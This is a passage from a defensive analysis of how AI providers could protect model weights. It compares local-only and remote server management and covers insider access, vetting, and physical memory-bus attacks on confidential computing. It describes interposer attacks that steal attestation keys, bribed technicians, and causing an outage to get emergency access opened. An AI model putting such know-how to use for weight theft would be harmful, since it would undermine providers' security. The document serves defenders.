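The chips have to enforce some of the rules themselves. An accelerator must reject firmware that its manufacturer hasn't signed, even when an intruder fully controls the server. It must also be able to block the server from reading its memory. This would greatly reduce what someone could steal through a BMC, but current chips don't meet all the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues warn that even with signed code, an attacker might leak data by combining approved operations in an unapproved order.

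The table shows how close these rules come to local-only management.

| Rule in the SL5 draft | Does it amount to local-only management? |
|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | Partly. It closes the internet route, but people at other secure sites can still use the network |
| No direct network connection between enclaves | Partly. It keeps an intruder in one enclave from directly reaching BMCs in another |
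| Large transfers on encrypted physical media | Yes for moving data, because someone has to handle the media. It doesn't cover commands |
| Only tested, signed code in enclaves | No. It limits what can run, wherever the person who sends it is |
| Accelerators accept only signed firmware | No. A signed update could still arrive over the network |
| Two people must approve operations on the weights | No. They could both approve through software |

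The draft contains no rule for BMCs or management ports. On a literal reading, a lab could meet every requirement and still let an engineer in San Francisco restart a server in the enclave through its BMC. That engineer would have to be in a secure building, so this is much safer than an ordinary jump host. But an intruder in the wider network might try the same route.

The omission probably doesn't mean that Thiergart and colleagues consider BMCs safe, since they say that SL5 needs many other controls, most of which they plan to take from existing US government standards. Still, management ports would fit a draft about measures that take years to arrange. A lab that wants a hardware switch on the link between each server and its BMC has to request it before the manufacturer builds the motherboard, just as it has to request security features in an accelerator before the chip is made.

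In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that every addition to a system gives attackers more to attack, and that reaching SL5 would require radically reducing complexity. She left open whether a lab could serve a model at that level. A public service can't air-gap its data plane, but it could air-gap its management plane. A commercial provider could therefore disconnect its management interfaces years before it is ready for the rest of SL5, if it can accept slower repairs.

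### How Apple removed the administrator's shell

Apple took a different approach with Private Cloud Compute, its system for AI requests too demanding for a customer's iPhone, iPad or Mac. *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a problem with most cloud services. During an outage, engineers use a *remote shell*, a command line on a distant server, to find out what is wrong. The shell gives them very broad access, which the company can do little to limit while they are using it. An engineer might copy customers' data by accident, and criminals try to steal engineers' credentials to get the same access.

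Apple's servers have no shell or interactive debugging tools, and nobody can add them while a server is running, because it runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it in advance. In this respect, the design is stricter than local-only management, which still lets a technician standing next to a server log in and run commands.

Apple also limited what the servers can record. They have no general-purpose logging system, and only logs and measurements that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave the machine. A programmer can't add code that records everything to diagnose a fault and then forget to remove it, which is one way customers' conversations end up in logs. The server also deletes each request after answering it, so Apple can't search old prompts, an ability Anthropic wanted to keep.

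Each server creates new random encryption keys for its data storage when its security chip restarts. An intruder who restarted the server from other software to read its disk would find the earlier data unreadable.

Apple can still change the software by issuing a new signed version, so updates are the most powerful remaining way to control the servers. To guard against misuse, Apple designed customers' devices to send requests only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry from the log unnoticed. If someone forced or tricked Apple into signing a malicious version, that version would have to appear in the log before customers' devices would trust it. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the actual software, so researchers might not find the problem until months after the damage began.

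In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run some of this work on Google's servers. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple extends the ban on privileged access to every layer of those servers, including the firmware and Google's operating system. For parts that could leak customers' data, Apple requires evidence from security hardware made by at least two independent companies. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple also developed an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the virtual machines, so that outsiders can inspect it.

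This matters to any model company that rents its servers, because a tenant restricted its host's administrators and did not rely on a contract alone to check the result. Apple is a very large customer with its own chip designers, and a smaller company might not get the same terms. Apple also planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so the service began without some of them.

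Apple designed the system to protect its customers' data, and a provider can't simply copy it to protect weights. A company that trains new models every few weeks needs to change its code far more often than Apple changes a finished service. But inference servers for a released model run the same software for long periods, and their engineers may rarely need a shell. A provider could remove shell access from the inference servers first and keep it on research machines.

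### Attacks that don't need a management port

Local-only management does not prevent attacks through the data plane. A customer who took over an inference server through a flaw like the ones in NVIDIA's Triton could copy the weights without using the BMC.

A malicious update can still reach a server that only people at the machine can manage. If an attacker gets into a manufacturer's systems and alters a firmware release before the manufacturer signs it, a technician who installs it from a USB drive puts the same malicious code on the server as an automatic network update would. Manual installation is slower, which gives the provider a chance to stop. If technicians update 200 servers on the first day and something looks wrong, the other servers still have the old firmware, whereas an automatic update might have reached them all within an hour. When the update is genuine, the same delay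 leaves known flaws in place for longer.

A compromised supplier can also tamper with a machine before delivery. Without a network connection, a hidden program in the BMC would have trouble receiving commands or sending out data. It could still damage the server on a preset date, or attack the operating system through the internal link and use the server's own network connection.

Stolen control plane permissions are probably the most serious gap. An intruder with the right account can request the key to the weights from the key management system, start a job that reads the weights, or create new administrator accounts. These are all normal software operations, so none requires visiting a machine. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported that the agents in the July 2026 intrusion used a BMC.

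Local-only management would therefore probably not have prevented that intrusion, but it could have made the recovery more certain. An intruder who controls a server's operating system may have changed its BMC as well as its files. If a hardware switch had already cut the link between each server's operating system and its BMC, Hugging Face's responders would not have had to search the BMCs for hidden code before returning the rebuilt servers to service.

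## What providers lose when they give up remote management

Large data centres return servers to service every day, and software does most of this work without anyone going to the machine. A provider that adopts local-only management has to send people to do some of these repairs. It will also recover more slowly from some large outages and take longer to install firmware fixes.

### Repairs without a technician

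Facebook (2020), now Meta, described how it deals with faulty servers. A program checks each server for hardware and connection faults and raises an alert, and a second program tries a standard fix. If that fails, a third can upgrade the firmware or reinstall the operating system. A technician gets a ticket only after that. When the cause is unclear, the software may suggest a restart or a firmware upgrade first, because neither requires anyone to touch the hardware.

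Local-only management would leave much of this in place, since many of these steps can run through a working operating system. The job scheduler can stop sending work to a broken server without using its BMC. The provider would lose the remote option when the operating system has frozen, the server won't start, or a change has to go through the BMC.

Fast recovery from failures matters more in AI training than in most computing. If one web server fails, the others carry on with slightly less capacity. GPUs that train a model together exchange results after every step, so one failed server usually halts them all. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts the interval between failures at that scale at 18 minutes. Restarting the job took Meta up to 10 minutes, which left only 44% of the time for training.

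### The cost in labour and idle hardware

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day, while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Assuming interruptions grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day. Assuming also that each one takes two people half an hour, the provider would need 47 person-hours a day, or about six people on eight-hour shifts.

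Newer figures vary widely. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a smaller cluster of newer GPUs in late 2025. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on diagnosing faulty machines, cites earlier estimates for very large clusters.

| Source | Failure rate | Failures a day at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 419 in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs | About 47 |
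| Lablup | 17 in 55 days on 504 GPUs | About 61 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, job with about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | About 29, assuming eight GPUs per server |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 80 |
| Wen and colleagues | One every 15 to 18 minutes | 80 to 96 |

With the same staffing, this range gives 29 to 96 person-hours a day. Scaling Meta's rate at 32,000 GPUs up to 100,000 gives little more than a third of Meta's own figure for 100,000, so scaling in simple proportion can be badly wrong.

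Even at the highest figure, the labour is cheap compared with the hardware. If a technician costs $100 an hour and a GPU $2 an hour, the 96 person-hours would cost $9,600 a day, while the whole cluster costs $200,000 an hour. A day of this labour would therefore cost less than leaving the cluster idle for three minutes.

Most failures don't need anyone at the machine. During 54 days of Llama 3 training, only three interruptions required significant manual intervention, and automation handled the rest. Even those three may have included some that an engineer fixed by typing commands from a desk. But the figure covers only the work needed to keep the job running, so it probably leaves out many later visits to replace broken parts.

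Lablup's records give a rough idea of how many extra visits local-only management would cause. Of the 17 failures, six needed a GPU reset and two needed a software restart, which staff can normally do through a working operating system. Five were other problems, such as slow performance. The remaining four are the clearest cases for a BMC. Two servers needed a reboot after losing contact with a GPU, and nobody could reach the other two over the network. Four failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs would scale to about 14 visits a day on 100,000 GPUs. Four events are very few to scale up from, but 14 is probably a better guess than 61, which counts all 17 failures.

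A site this size needs technicians even with remote management. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the faults needed repair by the vendor. If that means 2–5% of servers, a cluster of 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each would have roughly 8 to 21 failures a day.

The larger loss is the time a failed server spends waiting for a technician. Meta keeps spare GPUs on standby, so the job can restart before anyone repairs the failed server. If 80 servers fail each day and each waits four hours for a technician, about 13 are out of service at any moment, or 0.1% of the cluster. If technicians come only once a day, the average wait is 12 hours and about 40 servers are out, or 0.3%. A provider can probably afford that many spares. In some designs, though, the spares should be in the same rack as the servers they replace,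 because the GPUs in a rack are linked so closely that a server in another rack is a poor substitute.

Without spares, this kind of training would make very little progress under local-only management if failures came every 18 minutes and the whole job had to wait half an hour for a technician after each one. Salpekar and colleagues reduce the need for quick repairs by dividing the cluster into groups that each train a copy of the model. When a server fails, only its group restarts and the others continue. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training to 80%.

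Some faults take several visits to repair. Wen and colleagues describe servers with more than 100 replaceable parts. A technician reseats or replaces a suspect part, the server goes through hours of tests, and the cycle repeats if it fails. If every restart between tests also needs a person, each cycle takes longer. Better diagnosis can recover some of this time. Google's system cut average repair time by about 18% on GPU servers and 16% on servers with Google's own AI chips. The provider can also replace its worst machines early. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of large jobs.

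### The Facebook outage of October 2021

Average failure rates don't show what happens when everything fails at once. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a Facebook engineer ran a command to check capacity on the network between the company's data centres, and it disconnected all of them. According to Facebook (2021), an auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The company's DNS servers, which translate web names into network addresses, could no longer contact the data centres and withdrew themselves from the internet, so nobody outside could find Facebook's services.

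The same failure stopped engineers from repairing it remotely. Both the main network and the out-of-band network were down, and many internal diagnostic tools needed DNS. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but the buildings were hard to enter, the secure access procedures took extra time to activate, and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access.

Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that Facebook's outage lasted about seven hours and that employees were locked out of their offices. In NANOG's *Disaster Recovery Process* (2021), a mailing-list discussion among network operators, one contributor warned that the press had exaggerated the lockout stories. Facebook's account describes slow entry procedures and doesn't mention doors that failed to open.

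Once the network was back, Facebook still had to restore its services gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and bringing everything back at once could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. Engineers knew how to restore services safely from regular drills in which they took a whole data centre or region offline, but they had never practised losing the entire network between sites.

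Remote management did not help here because it failed along with everything else. A local-only provider might have recovered faster, since it would already have had authorised staff in each building who were used to working on the machines. Facebook had to arrange much of this during the emergency.

Remote management has the advantage if the servers fail but the management network still works. Suppose a bad update freezes all 12,500 servers. Ten pairs of technicians, taking five minutes per server, would need 104 hours to restart them, or more than four days around the clock. They could go faster by cutting the power one rack at a time. With remote management, a few engineers could probably restart the whole site in an hour or two. A local-only provider should therefore try each update on a small group of servers first, and plan how it would restart the rest.

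### Slower firmware fixes

New training hardware needs frequent maintenance, including urgent security patches and firmware updates, according to *TrainMover* (2024). During the Llama 3 run, Meta installed firmware and operating system upgrades automatically, even though this interrupted training at least once a day. Some updates also prevent breakdowns. Salpekar and colleagues traced a growing number of storage drive failures to a firmware bug that stopped the drives from accepting new data.

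If ten pairs of technicians work in parallel and each pair spends ten minutes per server, they can update 480 servers in an eight-hour day. The whole cluster takes 26 days, and the average server waits 13. In the meantime, the internal link between each server and its BMC may still be open to attack.

This delay can cancel the security gain from local-only management when a flaw is already known. Suppose an intruder has a 0.1% chance per day of exploiting the flaw on a given server over the management network, and a 0.02% chance through the operating system. If a remote update takes two days, the total risk is about 0.24%. With local-only management, the intruder can only go through the operating system, but the flaw stays open for 13 days on average, so the total risk is about 0.26%.

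Local-only management still protects better than remote management against unreported flaws, and against known ones if the provider cuts the internal link. A provider that leaves the link open should either update the BMCs of its most sensitive servers first or allow signed updates over the network, though allowing network updates reopens one of the paths it wanted to close.

### Partial designs

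A provider could allow remote restarts and temperature readings, which it needs constantly, and require someone to be at the machine for firmware changes, virtual disks and the remote console. This would avoid most site visits. But the same BMC handles all these functions, so a login bypass like the MegaRAC flaw could give an intruder access to the restricted ones too.

A safer option would be to disconnect the BMC from the network and restart the server through a remotely controlled power outlet, with the server set to start when power returns. An intruder who took over the outlets could halt a training run but couldn't use them to open a console or rewrite firmware. This is probably the best compromise for a provider that worries more about theft than sabotage, because restarts are the remote function it would miss most often.

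Another compromise keeps automated repair but confines it to the building. Software on a local management network restarts and reinstalls servers by fixed rules, and engineers elsewhere can read its reports but can't send it commands. Repairs stay fast, but an intruder who gets into that network can still attack the BMCs, and someone has to visit the site to change the rules.

Robots could eventually do some of the physical work. Meta is testing machines that swap cables, reseat parts and restart servers, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). They are slower than people, work under supervision and can't yet handle the dense cabling of NVIDIA's GB300 systems. Microsoft has shown a robot removing and replacing every connector on a GB200 GPU switch.

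The security risk depends on who can give the robot orders. In Microsoft's plan for "self-maintaining systems", software directs the robots. If that software accepts commands from outside the building, an intruder could have a robot reconnect a management cable or press the button meant to prove a person is there. A provider that relies on physical presence has to keep robots away from those cables and buttons, or at least make them take orders only from inside the site.

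### Emergency access

Any of these designs needs a way to restore remote management in a crisis. The provider could install the connection in advance and leave it unplugged in a sealed cabinet. Two people would break the seal and connect only the affected part of the site. A separate system would record every command. After a fixed time, staff would unplug the connection and replace any passwords they had used.

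The emergency route must not depend on the systems it is meant to restore. One network operator in the NANOG discussion advised keeping physical keys outside any area locked by the electronic door system, and ensuring that door controls work without the internet. The provider should also test the procedure, including in a drill that assumes the main network, the out-of-band network and DNS are all down.

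Requiring two people to approve an action could be dangerous during a fire or electrical fault. Organisations should consider this risk when safety requires an immediate response, according to the NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues adopt for two-person approval. One person should therefore be able to shut down equipment, even if enabling remote access requires two.

An intruder may also cause an outage so that staff will open the emergency connection. Staff under pressure to restart an expensive cluster may not stop to ask why it failed. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack and recovering from it. A rule written in advance that requires security staff to approve the connection would make it easier to wait.

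### Who would accept the cost

Companies with very large clusters have built their operations around automation. Meta credits it with handling nearly all the Llama 3 interruptions, and Wen and colleagues want to move towards "self-healing" data centres. They are writing about reliability, so it is only an inference that they would resist local-only management. But cloud companies also compete on how quickly they deliver new hardware, which slower testing and repair would delay.

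Thiergart and colleagues believe that stopping the most capable states requires bold measures, some far from current practice. Their draft SL5 standard would require two authorised people in the most secure areas at all times and an escort for any visiting vendor. If vendors came 8 to 21 times a day, escorting them could easily take more labour than restarting frozen servers by hand.

They don't ask labs to work this way yet, only to be ready to move to SL5 at short notice. A provider could treat management access similarly, by installing the hardware switches and spare servers now and keeping remote repair until it judges the threat serious enough. This postpones most of the drawbacks, but a state that got into the BMCs before remote access ended might already have altered their firmware.

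After the 2021 outage, Facebook judged that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from an event it hoped would be rare. That judgement supports strict physical security more than it supports local-only management, which would also slow ordinary repairs. Local-only management is easiest to justify for inference servers, because other servers can take over the requests while one waits for a technician. A large training run needs more spares, and its managers have to be willing to leave a broken server alone until someone can reach it.

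## What an attacker or insider can do with physical access

A technician repairing a server can do things that no remote user can, such as fitting a new part, removing a drive or pressing the button that confirms someone is present. Local-only management gives the technician even more power, because the server's console port now provides the access that administrators used to get by logging in remotely. But it also shuts out nearly everyone else, so an attacker abroad who could once have tried a stolen password on a BMC now has to get somebody into the building.

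### Who can reach the machine

| Who | Why they are there | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technicians | They repair and replace servers every day | Use console ports, swap parts, or keep a drive they were meant to destroy |
| Contractors | They maintain the power, cooling and cabling | Work near the racks with tools and a good reason to be there |
| The building owner's staff | They run the guards, keys and door system | Let someone in, or remove an entry from the door records |
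| Suppliers | They deliver equipment and take it away for repair | Tamper with a server before it arrives or after it leaves |
| Intruders | They have no business there | Pose as any of these people, or bribe or threaten one of them |

If the provider rents its servers, most of these people work for other companies, and it may not even know their names.

The number of people with physical access matters as much as their character. Suppose 300 people can enter the server rooms, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of giving in to a bribe or a threat. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 26%. With 150 people, it is about 14%. Local-only management increases this risk because it needs more technicians.

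### From the fence to the server

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues shows how strict visitor controls could become. It borrows many of its building rules from the US standard for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. It calls an area that may hold protected information a *Red Zone*. A *Black Zone* can be in the same building but has no network path to that information.

The outer layers may include a fence, a guarded entrance and a controlled area around the Red Zone. Their main purpose is to detect an intruder early. The Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows, and sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Under the intelligence rules, guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved containers, and within five if they are not. A running server can't be locked in such a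 container, so the five-minute limit presumably applies.

The visitor then passes through a *mantrap*, a small space between two doors that can't both be open at once. It requires more than one proof of identity, and its sensors check that only one person has entered. This stops an intruder from following an employee through the door and makes it harder for employees to use each other's badges. It doesn't stop a malicious employee who is authorized to enter.

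The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest, SenL-5, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Even an employee at the fourth level needs a SenL-5 colleague with them the whole time. An escort is useful only if they understand the work they are watching. A guard could stop a contractor from opening the wrong rack, but probably couldn't tell a normal memory module from one with an extra circuit board underneath.

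The two-person rule covers the SenL-5 staff themselves. If an attacker has recruited one technician out of 300, that technician is never alone with a server. If the attacker has recruited two, the risk depends on how the provider forms the pairs. With permanent pairs chosen at random, the chance that the two work together is about 0.3%. If the provider draws a new pair for each visit and makes 14 visits a day, the chance that they are paired at least once in a year is about 11%.

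NIST's guidance, which the draft adopts, nevertheless suggests rotating people in two-person approvals to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation makes it harder for two colleagues to build trust and plan a theft, and a recruiter can't tell which second person to approach. The provider has to decide whether it is more worried about colleagues who corrupt each other or about an outsider who recruits several people separately. Either way, staff shouldn't be able to choose their own partners or swap shifts unnoticed.

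Locks on the racks limit what a visitor can reach once inside. A provider could use electronic locks that open only the rack named on the repair ticket, and cover the console ports on the other servers. For systems that process the most sensitive models, the draft also requires shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding is meant to prevent anyone from recovering secrets from the equipment's electronic emissions. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided whether these systems need their own racks, rooms or buildings.

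Tamper detection has to cover what an attacker does after opening the rack. The draft requires protection wherever an accelerator holds data in readable form, including its computing cores and memory. A chip that detects an attack might erase its secrets. The draft also calls for staff to inspect critical parts before first use and at intervals afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Repeated inspection matters because someone could tamper with a part during repairs after delivery.

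The record of a visit should show who came, who escorted them, which rack they opened and which parts they brought in or took out. The provider can compare this with the server's audit logs. Memory modules normally can't be changed while a server is running, so if a shutdown coincides with a visit but has no repair ticket, the provider should inspect the server. The draft requires a log of everything an escorted visitor does, but it also bans cameras and microphones from Red Zones, in a rule aimed mainly at conferencing equipment. If that ban also covers security cameras, the record of what happened inside depends largely on the escort's honesty.

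Visitors also need to be checked when they leave, because a bandwidth limit that would make a terabyte take three months to transfer doesn't stop someone from carrying the same data out on a drive in their pocket.

### Private vetting against a state

These rules depend on the small group of people at SenL-5. Under the draft, all staff fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form for US security clearance applicants. For the top two levels, the company also interviews applicants and people who know them. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and monitors staff in between. People at the higher levels must report their travel and foreign contacts, and those at the top accept restrictions on what they do after they leave.

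Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and doubt that it is enough against the most capable states. A company can check public records and call references, but it can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can monitor staff. A foreign service could evade vetting by recruiting someone with a clean record before they apply, or by approaching an employee soon after a check.

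Under the intelligence rules, a government official approves each site, whereas the draft lets the company's own security chief or site manager do it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Self-certification is a weak point because the person who signs may be under pressure to open the data centre on time.

The draft suggests several ways for governments to help, including classified contracts, shared information and new legal powers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering staff, buildings, hardware and software. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that the SL5 team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. Mock sites could show whether technicians can still work quickly under these rules, but they could not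 show whether the vetting would catch a spy.

### Attacks on the memory bus

These measures still matter when a server uses confidential computing, which encrypts the server's main memory to keep the company running it from reading the data. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that used an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed on the wires between the processor and the memory modules (the memory bus).

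The attacks affect Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which each protect a whole virtual machine. DDR4 is the older type of server memory and DDR5 is the newer.

| Attack | Products | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Access to protected memory, including the ability to read and change it on SGX |
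| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key that Intel servers use to prove they are genuine |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The same kind of key from a fully updated Intel server, and secret keys from a protected program on an AMD server |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. The Leuven researchers say that data-centre maintenance staff, for example, could reach the motherboard to carry it out, and that it leaves no trace. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the team as saying that the device used in the attack behaves normally while the server starts, passes "all trust checks", and turns malicious later.

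Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the WireTap attack and then extended the work to newer servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). *TEE.fail* reports that earlier research put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. The Georgia Tech and Purdue team built theirs from second-hand parts, at a price within the budget that RAND assigns to an amateur.

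The attacks are also quick. WireTap takes less than 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. Guards who arrived within the five-minute limit would probably interrupt a burglar in time, but an authorised technician wouldn't set off the alarm.

The stolen key has the widest consequences of these results. Servers use such keys to sign the evidence for remote attestation, so an attacker who has one can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. Chuang and colleagues also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and ran GPU work without protection while passing NVIDIA's check. If a provider's key management system releases the decryption key for the weights after such a check, it could therefore send that key to an unprotected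 machine.

### Why the encryption stops the operator but not the technician

The operator's software can reach memory only through the processor, which can block access. An interposer sits on the wires outside the processor, so the processor can't block it. The interposer can read only encrypted data, but these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address the same way. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this repetition as a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail, because patterns in the encrypted data reveal information.

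AMD's newest server chips can hide even the encrypted data from the operator's software, which blocks an earlier kind of attack. Chuang and colleagues got around this by reading the encrypted data from the wires rather than through software.

Intel's older version of SGX, for personal computers, varied its encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version protects up to a terabyte, which makes confidential computing practical for large AI models. The design that allows this larger capacity also makes SGX weaker against someone with physical access to the board.

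### The chip makers' reply

Intel (2025) responded to the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not list them as vulnerabilities. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

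The companies did say beforehand, as they claim, that physical attacks were out of scope. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) even argues that the new results confirm that the exclusion was correct. According to the paper, AMD's design protects against a technician who handles a switched-off server, but relies on whoever hosts a running server not to attack the hardware.

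The host and the operator are usually the same company, so a customer who buys confidential computing because it doesn't trust the host's administrators still has to trust the host's technicians. That may be reasonable, since a malicious technician, unlike an administrator, has to be in the room. But sellers and researchers don't always make clear that this trust is required. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidentiality for models even in shared or cloud environments. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) includes "someone with physical access" among the people who could read a model's weights, and then says that confidential computing closes the gap, which is too strong a claim after TEE.fail.

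### Fixes and follow-ups

No fix so far removes the weakness. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has said it can't correct the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust repair in new hardware.

Some partial defences exist. Intel's newer Xeon processors have an optional mode that checks whether memory has changed, which Intel recommends against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail reads memory without changing it, so this check is unlikely to stop it. AMD has added a start-up test for memory that responds to the wrong addresses. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) points out that Battering RAM evades this test by operating normally until the test is over.

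The same paper reports a worse problem on Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys. Physical security doesn't prevent that attack, so a provider should be wary of attestation from these chips wherever they are.

Most of the other work tries to establish who has the machine. In Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each of its processors. A customer checks this certificate along with the usual attestation, which adds about five milliseconds. A key extracted from the attacker's own server fails the check because the organisation hasn't signed a certificate for that server's processor. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD can issue attestation keys tied to a particular cloud company.

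These schemes prove which organisation manages a server, but they don't prove that everyone in its building is honest. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can access the organisation's own machines. A bribed technician at a certified data centre could attack a server whose certificate is still valid.

### What this means in rented space

The three attacks target the server's main memory, whereas a running model's weights are mostly in the accelerator's own memory, inside the chip package. The weights are harder to reach there with an interposer, but they are not safe. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how they reach the GPU over an unencrypted connection from the host. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts that connection, but Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on the server processor's protection, which TEE.fail broke.

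A model company that rents servers should treat confidential computing as a defence against the host's software and remote staff, and negotiate physical security at the building separately. It can ask for its own locked area, two-person visits, notice before anyone opens a rack, and copies of the visit records. It can also list each processor's identity number at installation and release keys only to listed processors. When a server leaves for repair or sale, the company should remove its processors from the list that day.

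How much of this an attacker can do depends partly on the host. The Ritual employee's post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, and calls Amazon's and Microsoft's comparable. Amazon and Microsoft also sign evidence that a protected workload is running on their infrastructure. Smaller hosts such as OVH and OpenMetal had no such evidence at the time of the post, so an attestation from one of their servers looked the same as one from a machine in an attacker's garage. A smaller host may have excellent physical security, but the customer has to visit to confirm it.

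### Does one stolen copy settle the argument?

One argument for local-only management is that physical attacks scale badly. One person can attack only one building at a time, may leave fingerprints or be caught on camera, and can go to prison. The same post calls an interposer attack "loud" because someone has to get the equipment past the guards, install it and collect the data, and several people may know about it. KU Leuven's statement that Battering RAM leaves no trace is consistent with this, because the evidence would be in visit records and people's memories rather than on the server.

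A low rate of attacks is little reassurance, because a thief needs to succeed only once. The provider can't take back stolen weights or, as RAND points out, monitor their use.

The risk of arrest still matters because it limits the number of attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt through a technician has a 20% chance of success and a 40% chance of an arrest that ends the operation. The attacker then has a one in three chance of getting the weights before an arrest. A remote attacker might have a 1% chance of success on each attempt and a 0.1% chance of being stopped for good, which gives about a 91% chance of eventually succeeding. The remote campaign is far more dangerous in this example, even though each physical attempt is 20 times as likely to work.

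In the same example, the provider can cut the technician's chance from one in three to one in five by either halving the chance that an attempt works or doubling the chance of an arrest. So better tamper detection and visit records help about as much as better locks.

This reasoning doesn't apply to two kinds of attacker. The first buys a server and extracts its attestation key at home, with no risk of arrest. This attacker still has to trick the provider into sending the weights or the key that decrypts them to the wrong machine, and a list of approved processors should prevent that. The second is a government with legal power over the host. It may be able to order the host to cooperate and keep quiet, so it doesn't need to bribe anyone or break in. The best defence is to keep the most valuable weights out of countries whose governments the provider has reason to fear.

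A foreign state without such power can replace an agent it loses, so an arrest may only delay it. It would still have to recruit people inside a guarded building, which is slower and riskier than sending commands from abroad. The deterrent is much stronger for criminals, who can choose an easier target. All of this assumes the site can detect and identify an attacker. If a host can't tell who was in the server room last week, local-only management gives control of the machines to people nobody is watching. The provider should fix the doors and the visit records first.
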